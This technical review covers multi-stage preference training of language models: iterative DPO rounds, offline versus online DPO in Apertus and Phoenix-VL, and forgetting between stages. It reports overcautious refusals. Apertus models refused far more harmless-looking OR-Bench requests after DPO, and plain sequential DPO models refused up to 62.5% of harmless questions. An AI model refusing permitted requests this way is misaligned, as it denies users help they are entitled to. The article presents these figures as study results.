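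The judge catches subtler errors. In one pair, both answers summarise an English court document about lay helpers for people without a lawyer. The document says a court may let such a helper address it in certain circumstances. The rejected answer changes this to "exceptional circumstances" and adds a case that the document doesn't cite. The judge gave the rejected answer 0.71 for factuality and the chosen answer 0.94.

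Stage 2 uses a higher β, a lower learning rate and a single pass over the data, to protect what the model learned in stage 1. It lasts 67 steps, compared with 382 for stage 1.

### Did Thomson's second stage help?

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues tested the model with reward@k, a version of pass@k for graded answers that measures the expected best reward among k attempts. If four attempts at a task score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, reward@1 is their average, 0.5. Reward@2 is the average of the higher score in each of the six possible pairs, about 0.67. As with pass@k, greater consistency alone would do little to raise the score at large k.

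DPO raised reward@k at every k tested, on summarisation, varied queries, citation quality and questions about the model's identity. The prompts were new to the model and were not used in the mixture search, so this is good evidence that DPO helped. However, the test compares the model before both DPO stages with the model after both, so it cannot isolate the effect of the second. Stage 2 would be expected to improve citation quality, but stage 1 also trained the model to prefer answers that its documents supported. Testing the checkpoint between the two stages would show what the second one added, and would take fairly little compute.

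### Fresh answers from an improved model

A further stage can also train for the same goal as the previous one. After DPO, a model makes fewer of the mistakes in its old preference pairs, so it has less to learn from them. Its new answers contain the mistakes it still makes. A preference model usually picks the best and worst of several new answers to make each pair. In a simple example of a second round, *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a model to explain the internal features of other models. The model from the first DPO round generated the answers for the second round and served as its new reference.

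Repeated rounds were already common in 2024. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of SFT and DPO, collecting new preference data with its latest models each time. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with one stage of DPO, then three iterations of a related method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). DPO trains the model to widen the gap between two answers, no matter how much worse the rejected one is. RPO instead trains the model to match that gap to the difference between the answers' reward-model scores. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes continued improvement with each iteration of RPO.

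Early results on reasoning were less encouraging, until Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, built preference pairs from the model's own successful and unsuccessful chains of reasoning. Repeated rounds raised Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They found that an extra SFT term on the winning answer was crucial. Thomson's loss has a similar term.

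*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) gives scores after each round for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each range below covers three win rates.

| Training on fixed pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 68.0–69.4% | 76.1–81.2% | 83.0–85.4% |
| RPO | 75.9–79.3% | 85.2–88.5% | 90.3–92.9% |

The third round added less than the second for both methods, though a win rate has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. A single round of online RPO reached 82.1–85.7%, about the same as three rounds of offline DPO. The later rounds also introduced new prompts, so we can't attribute the gains to fresh answers alone.

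### One pass or several?

Resetting the reference model between DPO stages may have helped phi-4 by itself. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such resets help by splitting one dataset into several DPO stages for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images.

Their labels came from rubrics, checklists written for each question. Each item had a weight and a reference answer, and a judge gave it no, half or full credit. Of the 32 answers the model wrote to each prompt, the chosen one had to satisfy nearly all the essential items, and the rejected one had to clearly fail some of them.

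| Training | Perception | Understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One DPO pass | 63.02 | 75.73 | 71.27 | 48.62 | 59.27 |
| Three successive splits | 62.82 | 77.00 | 71.27 | 51.62 | 61.01 |

Yu and colleagues trained a model on three splits of the preference data, with a new reference model for each, and raised its average score by 1.74 points, mostly through better reasoning scores. They attribute the gain to updating the reference model. They seem to have built all the preference pairs before splitting them, so newly generated answers probably don't explain the gain.

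A reset may have mattered more than usual here because β was fairly high, at 0.5. With a lower β, one pass might have moved the model just as far. The difference is also modest, since a single pass achieved about 80% of the total gain from DPO over the baseline of 52.36, which the model scored when it was only told to be concise. The researchers used their own benchmark and trained each version once.

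Labels also mattered in a separate experiment in the same paper. When Yu and colleagues chose pairs from the model's own answers by whether the final result was correct, the model's average on three public benchmarks fell from 81.14 to 75.82, but when they chose by rubric instead, it rose from 81.14 to 82.69. Both versions used on-policy data, so fresh answers can make a model worse if the labels miss important faults. This fits Zhang's view that much of the advantage of repeated rounds comes from the preference model that labels the answers.

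### When do the gains stop?

More rounds eventually bring smaller gains, and sometimes losses. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO reached a win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano after two rounds, then fell to 23.4% after the third. These win rates are corrected for answer length, so a change in length alone shouldn't explain the fall.

The model can drift over several rounds because each one resets the reference. *TPMM-DPO* tests using an average of the earlier models as the reference instead. The win rate rose to 31.6% after the third round with a simple average, and reached 38.8% with a learned weight for each earlier model. These results support the idea that drift caused the decline, and suggest that the usual choice of reference is not always the best.

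Scores do not always fall after a third round. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several iterative preference methods, averaging three training runs for each. INPO fell from 52.37% to 50.83% on Arena-Hard between its second and third rounds, while XPO declined on AlpacaEval in the second round and then recovered. The paper's own method, DENPO, trailed INPO on AlpacaEval after one round but led it on all four measures after two and three.

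On problems with checkable answers, gains can level off for a simpler reason. As in RLVR, the model learns nothing from problems that it always or never solves, and as it improves, fewer problems fall in between. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) identifies this as a likely cause, along with limits on the quality of automatically generated tests. When its researchers divided a mathematics dataset into five parts and used a different part in each round, the model improved consistently. A developer whose gains have stalled might therefore do better finding new problems than generating more answers to the old ones.

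### From fixed pairs to online pairs

The most detailed test of combining offline and online DPO comes from Apertus 1.5, an open family of models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre that appeared in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8B and a 70B model with SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. The 8B model had only online DPO, while the 70B model had offline DPO first and then online DPO.

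For the offline pairs, 24 models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. A large Qwen model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. The contrast was extreme, with average scores of 4.90 and 1.13. (The judge's own answers made up 21.6% of the chosen ones, and the researchers accept that it may have favoured them.)

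During online DPO, the current model writes 12 answers to each prompt at the smaller model size and 8 at the larger. A smaller, newer Qwen model scores the answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst form a pair. Xu and colleagues dropped the other three criteria because all four scores were strongly correlated. In their tests, the smaller judge was at least as accurate overall as the large one.

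The offline DPO stage uses a β of 25, and the online DPO stage uses 0.1. The offline loss divides by answer length, as Thomson's does, so its β multiplies an average change per token. For two answers of 250 tokens each, a β of 25 in this loss gives the same margin as a β of 0.1 in the standard loss.

### Why did the two Apertus models get different recipes?

Xu and colleagues compared four arrangements on an intermediate 8B checkpoint. The mixture adds offline pairs to every step of online training.

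| Training | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The sequence beat online DPO alone by 0.8 points on the benchmarks that guided development and by 1.5 points on six held-out benchmarks. These results suggest that the extra stage is worthwhile, but the researchers don't seem to have tried the sequence again. When they compared online DPO with the mixture again on four later checkpoints, online DPO did as well, so they chose it as the simpler recipe.

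In an earlier set of runs, a bug caused the "online" answers to come from the model at the start of the run instead of the current one, so these runs were offline DPO on fresh answers. One such run, which started from an offline DPO checkpoint, raised the average from 55.4 to 57.1. AlpacaEval rose from 27.2 to 41.0, but HumanEval fell from 80.0 to 73.2. A second round can evidently help even without continuous updates. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasional updates gave most of the benefit of online training.

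The settings used for the 8B model did not work at 70B. In a test on the previous generation's 70B model, online DPO shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 160. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate and a higher β prevented most of this damage. RLVR had already shortened the new 70B model's average answer from 367 tokens to 253. Offline DPO lengthened the answers again, so Xu and colleagues ran it before online DPO.

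The paper doesn't report the released 70B model's scores between its two DPO stages, but it does test offline DPO and online DPO separately, starting each from the same RLVR checkpoint. The last column below gives the released model's results, with averages calculated from its benchmark scores.

| 70B model | After RLVR | Offline DPO alone | Online DPO alone | Offline, then online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
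| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning | 60.9 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Coding | 74.1 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 56.0 |
| Degenerate answers | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 495 |

Running offline DPO and then online DPO seems to have combined the strengths of both methods. Offline DPO made answers longer and improved tool use, but lowered scores for knowledge and instruction following. Online DPO then appears to have recovered most or all of those losses and made degenerate answers much rarer, without shortening the other answers.

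This comparison is only approximate. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing scores between their development tests, partly because the evaluation suite changed. Reassuringly, the RLVR model has the same scores in both sources for the rows above. The online-only run also used twice the learning rate of the released model's online stage, so online training alone might have done better with a lower learning rate.

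### Apertus scores by stage

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B RLVR | 8B online DPO | 70B SFT | 70B RLVR | 70B offline + online DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Tool use | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
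| Refusals on OR-Bench | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.9 | 24.7 | 67.6 |
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of six held-out benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

DPO brought the largest gains in judged chat and tool use. The 70B model's answers nearly doubled in length during DPO, but longer answers can't easily explain the whole rise in its AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, because the score is corrected for length.

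The gains were smaller on held-out benchmarks. DPO added 5.9 points to the 70B model's development average but only 0.7 to its held-out average, and the model's score on a held-out set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 87.1 to 83.3. The 8B model gained 5.5 points on the development average and 2.4 on the held-out average. The researchers used development scores to guide their choices, so those scores probably overstate the benefit, though the held-out benchmarks are few and don't test chat or tool use.

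The main drawback is that both models refused far more OR-Bench requests after DPO. These requests all look harmful, but most are harmless. Some deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. About 11% of the preference prompts concerned safety.

The 8B model then had another short stage, this time to make it follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of the model's principles. A judge given the charter suggested improvements to the model's answers, and the model learned to answer as it would with those suggestions in its prompt. After 117 steps, its score for following the charter had risen from 56.8 to 66.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 32.7 to 42.7. Its MATH score fell from 44.6 to 41.4, and its held-out average fell by 0.9 points.

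Xu and colleagues left this third stage out of the 70B release because it seemed to harm the model's mathematics. They later traced the harm to a mismatch in how the two stages converted text into tokens. After they fixed the mismatch, the stage raised charter alignment by 2.4% and left most other abilities unchanged. Without the fix, people could easily have taken the drop in mathematics as evidence that a third stage damages a large model.

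### Online DPO after supervised training in Phoenix-VL

Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium uses online DPO as its only preference stage. HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, built the 123-billion-parameter model with the French company Mistral AI. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then further training on Singapore's law, policy and culture, then online DPO. Online DPO was meant to make the model more helpful and to fix its inconsistent style and never-ending answers.

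The current model writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss uses this probability instead of declaring a winner. With m for the reward margin between the first answer and the second, such a loss has the form

$$-p\,\log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-m)$$

and is smallest when σ(m) = p. If the reward model is only 55% sure, the best margin is 0.2, while at 95% it is about 2.9. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing the answers apart in both cases. This makes the method less sensitive to doubtful labels, which matter more online because nobody can inspect the pairs before training on them. The stage also included some existing answers that people had ranked, so it was not purely online.

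Training stopped early because the scores had levelled off. Afterwards, 3.8% of answers still never ended, and the model scored 62.4% on Arena-Hard v2. The HTX and Mistral researchers describe the 3.8% rate as an improvement but don't give the rate before this stage, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Before-and-after figures are available for a similar fault in Apertus, where degenerate answers fell from 1.7% to 0.6% in the 8B model during online DPO, and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the 70B model over its two DPO stages.

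## Does a later preference stage undo an earlier one?

A new preference stage normally doesn't train on the previous stage's preference pairs, and its loss doesn't directly reward keeping what the model learned from them. In DPO's idealised mathematics, this does less harm than one might expect, so the ideal case is a useful baseline for judging real training.

### Two perfect stages

The optimum of a DPO stage is its reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Suppose a first stage with reward r₁ starts from a model π₀ and reaches its optimum, π₁. A second stage takes π₁ as its reference and also reaches its optimum. Then

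$$\pi_2 = \frac{1}{Z_2}\,\pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta_2} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right)$$

Addition gives the same result in either order, so swapping the stages changes nothing. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses this argument to justify training an image-reading model in easy, medium and hard stages.

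Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One stage doubles the weight of answer 2, and the other triples the weight of answer 3.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After doubling | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| After doubling, then tripling | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After tripling | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| After tripling, then doubling | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

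In the first order, answer 2 is still 1.2 times as probable as answer 1 after the tripling stage, as it was after the doubling stage, even though its own probability drops from 0.46 to 0.35. The drop looks like forgetting, but an ideal later stage preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers that it rewards equally.

A later stage can also cancel the earlier one completely. If both stages use the same β and r₂ is the negative of r₁, the exponents sum to zero and the result is the original model. If both stages reward the same thing, their effects accumulate, and two identical stages have the same optimum as one stage with half the β. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A persona trait could grow much stronger when each cycle of DPO started from the previous cycle's model, but the traits tested with each cycle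 restarting from the original model did not grow.

### Why real stages differ

Real training uses finite data and stops early, so the result also depends on the starting model and the length of training. Errors can carry over from one round to the next. *TPMM-DPO* points out that a model distorted by noisy labels in one round becomes the reference for the next.

Another problem is that the pairs leave out most possible answers. Suppose the doubling stage only had pairs comparing answers 1 and 2. Its loss would fix the odds between those two but would not constrain the probability of answer 3. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15 for the three answers would satisfy it, but so would 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45.

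*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO has no performance guarantee when its pairs cover only some of the possible answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss does not explicitly raise the probability of good answers missing from the pairs. DPO can also lower the combined probability of the two answers in a pair, as it did in the experiments of *Rethinking DPO* (2025), and other answers then become more likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that these can include poor answers that were already likely after SFT. A later stage could therefore raise the probability of an answer that an earlier stage had made less likely, just because the new pairs omit it.

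The ideal case also assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. A network's shared parameters prevent this. *Commutator Memory* (2026) swaps the order of two updates while keeping the training data and the amount of training fixed. The resulting parameters contain a component that depends on the order, and reversing the order flips its sign.

Order also matters when a stage trains on the current model's own answers, because the earlier stage changes its training data. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers. RLVR produced a much stronger student, but distillation afterwards made it worse.

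### Four pairs of preferences, in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured how far one DPO stage disturbs another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preferences in turn, then repeated the experiment in the opposite order, for four datasets:

- HH-RLHF has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, with fewer than 1% of prompts in common.
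- HelpSteer2 has ratings for several qualities, from which they built pairs for verbosity and for coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a very strong signal.
- UltraFeedback supplied pairs for instruction following and honesty, which tend to favour the same answers.

They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Here the matrices had about 1% as many parameters as the model. Each stage made one pass over at most 9,000 pairs with a β of 0.3, and used the previous stage's model as its reference. In evaluation, however, they always measured the reward margin against the original model so that margins from different stages were comparable.

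On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228. In the opposite order, helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. On UltraFeedback, each stage substantially raised the other preference's margin.

In the ideal case, where a stage shifts every margin by the same amount wherever it starts, the margin after both stages should equal the sum of the margins that each stage produces alone. Bhandari and colleagues tested each first-stage model on both preferences, so both single-stage margins are available to compare with these figures.

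| Dataset and preference | Own stage only | Other stage only | Sum | Both, own stage first | Both, own stage last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
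| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

The sum predicts 13 of the 16 final margins to within 15%, and the other three to within about 27%. Harmlessness training lowered the HH-RLHF helpfulness margin by 0.508 when it started from the original model, and by 0.503 when it followed helpfulness training. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this drop, because it was nearly the same size whether or not there was earlier helpfulness training to undo.

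The study's other measure is the share of test pairs for which the model has widened the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The original model scores 50% by definition.

| Dataset and preference | Own stage only | Both, own stage first | Both, own stage last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
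| HelpSteer2: coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at about 96% through helpfulness training. Helpfulness fell from 67.3% to 57.4% when it was trained first, but reached only 58.7% when it was trained last. Across the eight preferences, training a preference last instead of first changed its final percentage by between −1.7 and +3.8 points. Much of that difference could be chance, because the test sets have only 422 to 1,000 pairs and each order had one training run. Combining two preferences lowered the percentages far more than putting either of them first did. A single stage on the mixed pairs might well have lowered them about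 as much, but Bhandari and colleagues didn't run one.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled from 0.622 to 1.230, but the share of improved pairs fell. A few very large gains can raise an average even if many pairs get slightly worse. Bhandari and colleagues treat the falling share as the clearer evidence, which seems right.

They also sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the chosen answer after stage 1, measured by average log-probability per token. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the strongest preference lost the most (0.093), while the weakest quarter didn't change. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter gained the most (0.805 for instruction following and 1.027 for honesty). A test set of only borderline cases could therefore miss most of the change in either direction.

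### What the gradients rule out

Bhandari and colleagues looked for direct conflict by comparing the gradients for the new and old preferences at several points in stage 2. A cosine of +1 between the gradients would mean that the same step was best for both preferences, and −1 would mean that the best step for one was the worst for the other. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles in all eight runs. The researchers call the evidence suggestive and conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. They suggest drift or the absence of old data instead.

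A near-zero cosine between the measured gradients makes constant, direct opposition unlikely, but it provides little evidence about weaker conflict. On UltraFeedback, each preference clearly helped the other, yet the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. Since the cosine did not detect this strong cooperation, it could also fail to detect conflict.

Noise is one likely reason, because a gradient from a small batch mixes a consistent signal with noise specific to those examples. If the signal made up a tenth of each gradient's length and the noise was unrelated, two exactly opposite signals would give a measured cosine of only −0.01. Small effects in a consistent direction can still add up over hundreds of steps. The measurements also covered only the LoRA parameters and one fixed batch of old pairs.

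A second test compared the whole stage 2 update with the adapter (the set of LoRA matrices) from stage 1. These were also at right angles, probably because half of the LoRA matrices start with random values. With the standard settings, those values alone would give the adapter a length of about 48.9, and after stage 1 the eight adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The test therefore mostly compared the stage 2 update with random starting values rather than what stage 1 had learned.

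### Fixed answers and written answers

Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed answers and didn't have the models write any. This makes the measurements exact and repeatable, but a larger margin doesn't mean the model will write anything like the chosen answer.

The loss of earlier preferences can look much worse in generated text. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, ran plain DPO through four stages, each rewarding answers that contained a different marker token. If the stages had combined ideally, the final model would have used all four markers. It used the last one in 99.7% of its answers, and the first, second and third in 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%.

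The test is artificial, and an earlier preference has more chances to be lost over four stages than over two. Still, each stage's pairs were neutral about the other markers, so a conflict between preferences can't explain the result. Shared parameters and answers that the pairs didn't cover are more likely causes. So the near-additive margins in Bhandari and colleagues' study don't guarantee that a model's behaviour will combine as neatly.

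### Opinions that later training fails to remove

Developers sometimes want a later stage to undo an earlier one, for instance to remove a political slant. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which methods can do this. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% across the sets in steps of 10 percentage points.

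They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Of the answers that match either group's majority view, their agreement score is the share that match the first group's. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each group's view equally often.

In the first experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data. When the models answered directly, every path exaggerated the imbalance in the final stage's data. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model agreed with that group more than 70% of the time. This exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, particularly after DPO, and strong when DPO came last. It was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

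In theory, DPO should have this effect. If judges prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts its reward 0.85 higher. With a β of 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 4,800, so a 70% preference becomes a near certainty.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove existing preferences. They used SFT to give Llama-3.1-8B eleven starting points, with agreement scores for Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99, and varied the mixture in the last stage.

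- A second round of SFT brought every starting point back to 0.5 with a final mixture between 40% and 60%.
- DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started. Extreme starting points needed a clear majority of opposing answers.
- Paths that included GRPO sometimes couldn't reach 0.5 with any mixture. Running DPO and then GRPO preserved the most of the original preference.

SFT trains the model to copy the mixture in its data, so balanced data pull it towards balance. DPO instead learns changes relative to the reference model. If half the pairs favour each side on similar questions, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which leaves the reference model's slant in place. DPO on a balanced preference set will therefore probably fail to neutralise an opinion.

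Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO after DPO is limited in the same way as RLVR on problems that are too easy or too hard, because DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers mostly agree.

Even a successful reversal may be fragile. After two later stages, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the opposing side's answers. Models whose first stage had favoured Republicans and whose last stage had favoured Democrats switched on 83% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 28% for models whose stages had all favoured Democrats. For the opposite reversal, the figures were 62% and 25%. Models with similar agreement scores can therefore differ in how easily further training changes their answers, depending on their earlier stages.

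Bhatia and colleagues also found that DPO builds on earlier training. Standard preference data had barely moved their models' stances, so they wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. SFT had already made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fairly likely to support immigration. DPO that favoured the supporting answers raised the probability of that stance by 53 percentage points. When they swapped the labels, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.

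Multiplication by a fixed factor would produce this pattern. If a model supports a policy 40% of the time and opposes it 5% of the time, multiplying the weight of support by ten raises it to 87%. Multiplying the weight of opposition by ten raises it only to 34%. (Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β held the model closer to its reference. The DPO objective implies the opposite, so that result needs checking.)

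The algorithm also mattered. With the same pairs, PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, changed support for immigration by at most 2 points. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, raised it by 15 points when the pairs favoured support.

### Adding the old reward to the new loss

Developers have several ways to protect an earlier preference. The simplest is a gentler later stage, such as Thomson's, with its higher β and lower learning rate. Lou and colleagues instead change the loss. Their method, SPO, maximises the new reward on condition that the old one stays above a threshold. The optimum is

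$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\, r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

where α sets how much the old reward matters. SPO needs no old pairs, because the earlier models already contain the old reward. For each new pair, it calculates how far stage 1 widened the gap between the two answers, multiplies that margin by α and subtracts the result from the new margin inside the loss.

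Suppose stage 1 taught helpfulness and stage 2 teaches harmlessness. In one new pair, the chosen answer is a refusal with a stage 1 margin of −10. With α at 0.1, the quantity inside σ starts at +1 instead of 0, and the update strength drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If stage 1 had favoured the refusal with a margin of +10, the strength would rise to 0.73. SPO therefore updates most strongly on pairs where both preferences agree.

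Lou and colleagues added unhelpful refusals to their data, then trained Llama 2 models on it, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those from plain sequential DPO.

| Test | SPO win rate, 7B | SPO win rate, 13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 41.9% | 57.5% |
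| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 40.5% | 54.3% |

The 7B model kept its helpfulness at some cost to harmlessness. Models trained with plain DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of 200 harmless questions, depending on the number of passes over the harmlessness data, while the SPO model refused none. In the test with four marker tokens, 50.3% of the SPO model's answers contained all four, compared with none of the plain DPO model's.

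These are large effects for an α of 0.1, which in the ideal case only raises the weight of the old reward by 10%. Most of the benefit presumably comes from the weaker updates on conflicting pairs, long before training nears an optimum. The added refusals also made the conflict unusually sharp. With the original data and harmlessness first, SPO again mainly protected the first preference, winning 76–77% of the harmlessness comparisons but only 53–56% of those on helpfulness.

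### Replaying old pairs

Another remedy is to mix some old data into the new stage. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this can work even if the developer has kept none of that data, though its experiment did not involve preference training. A tiny model learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another. It forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself.

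Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, tested replay on six preference datasets in sequence, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. After each dataset, they put a random 20% of its pairs into a buffer of fixed size, which they mixed into the next. Their own method adds two steps to replay:

1. It multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(margin))², which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to about 0.014 at a margin of 2. Pairs that the model has already learned then have little influence.
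2. After each dataset, it edits the parameter update. It keeps the main directions of change, discards the rest as noise, and halves whatever overlaps with the updates from earlier datasets.

The table gives a language-model judge's scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column is the average change in score on each earlier dataset from when the model learned it to the end of training.

| Training | Change on earlier datasets | Final average |
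|---|---:|---:|
| One after another | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| With replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six at once | | 57.0 |
| A separate model for each | | 54.8 |

Replay closed more than half of the gap between plain sequential training and training on everything at once, and LifeAlign closed all of it. Most of its improvement over replay came from the editing step. Editing with replay but without the changed loss reached a final average of 55.6, while the changed loss without editing reached 51.8.

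Replay alone came closer to LifeAlign on other models, trailing it by 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 0.7 on Mistral-7B, where LifeAlign still lost 1.7 points on earlier datasets. The training also included SFT at 20 times the learning rate of DPO, so DPO may not have caused all of the forgetting. The editing step treats any overlap with earlier updates as conflict, although overlap could equally mean that two datasets teach the same thing, as the UltraFeedback preferences seem to.

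Training on all six datasets at once required no special method, so a developer who still has the old pairs can often avoid the problem by training on everything together. Joint training also matters for SFT followed by DPO, because researchers have proved that this sequence can end in a suboptimal compromise. Sequential remedies are most useful when the old data are gone or retraining would cost too much.

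### Adding objectives one at a time

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every old objective active and controls when new ones enter. It uses PPO rather than DPO, and a large language model scores each answer on 15 qualities, including accuracy, candour and creativity. A short trial run ranks the qualities from hardest to easiest to improve. Training starts with the hardest and adds the next once the scores for all the active qualities are close to their best so far, or once a step limit is reached. Within each answer, the lowest-scoring qualities get the most weight.

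| Average of 16 benchmark scores | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| All 15 objectives from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |
| Adapted SPO | 6.6 | 23.1 |

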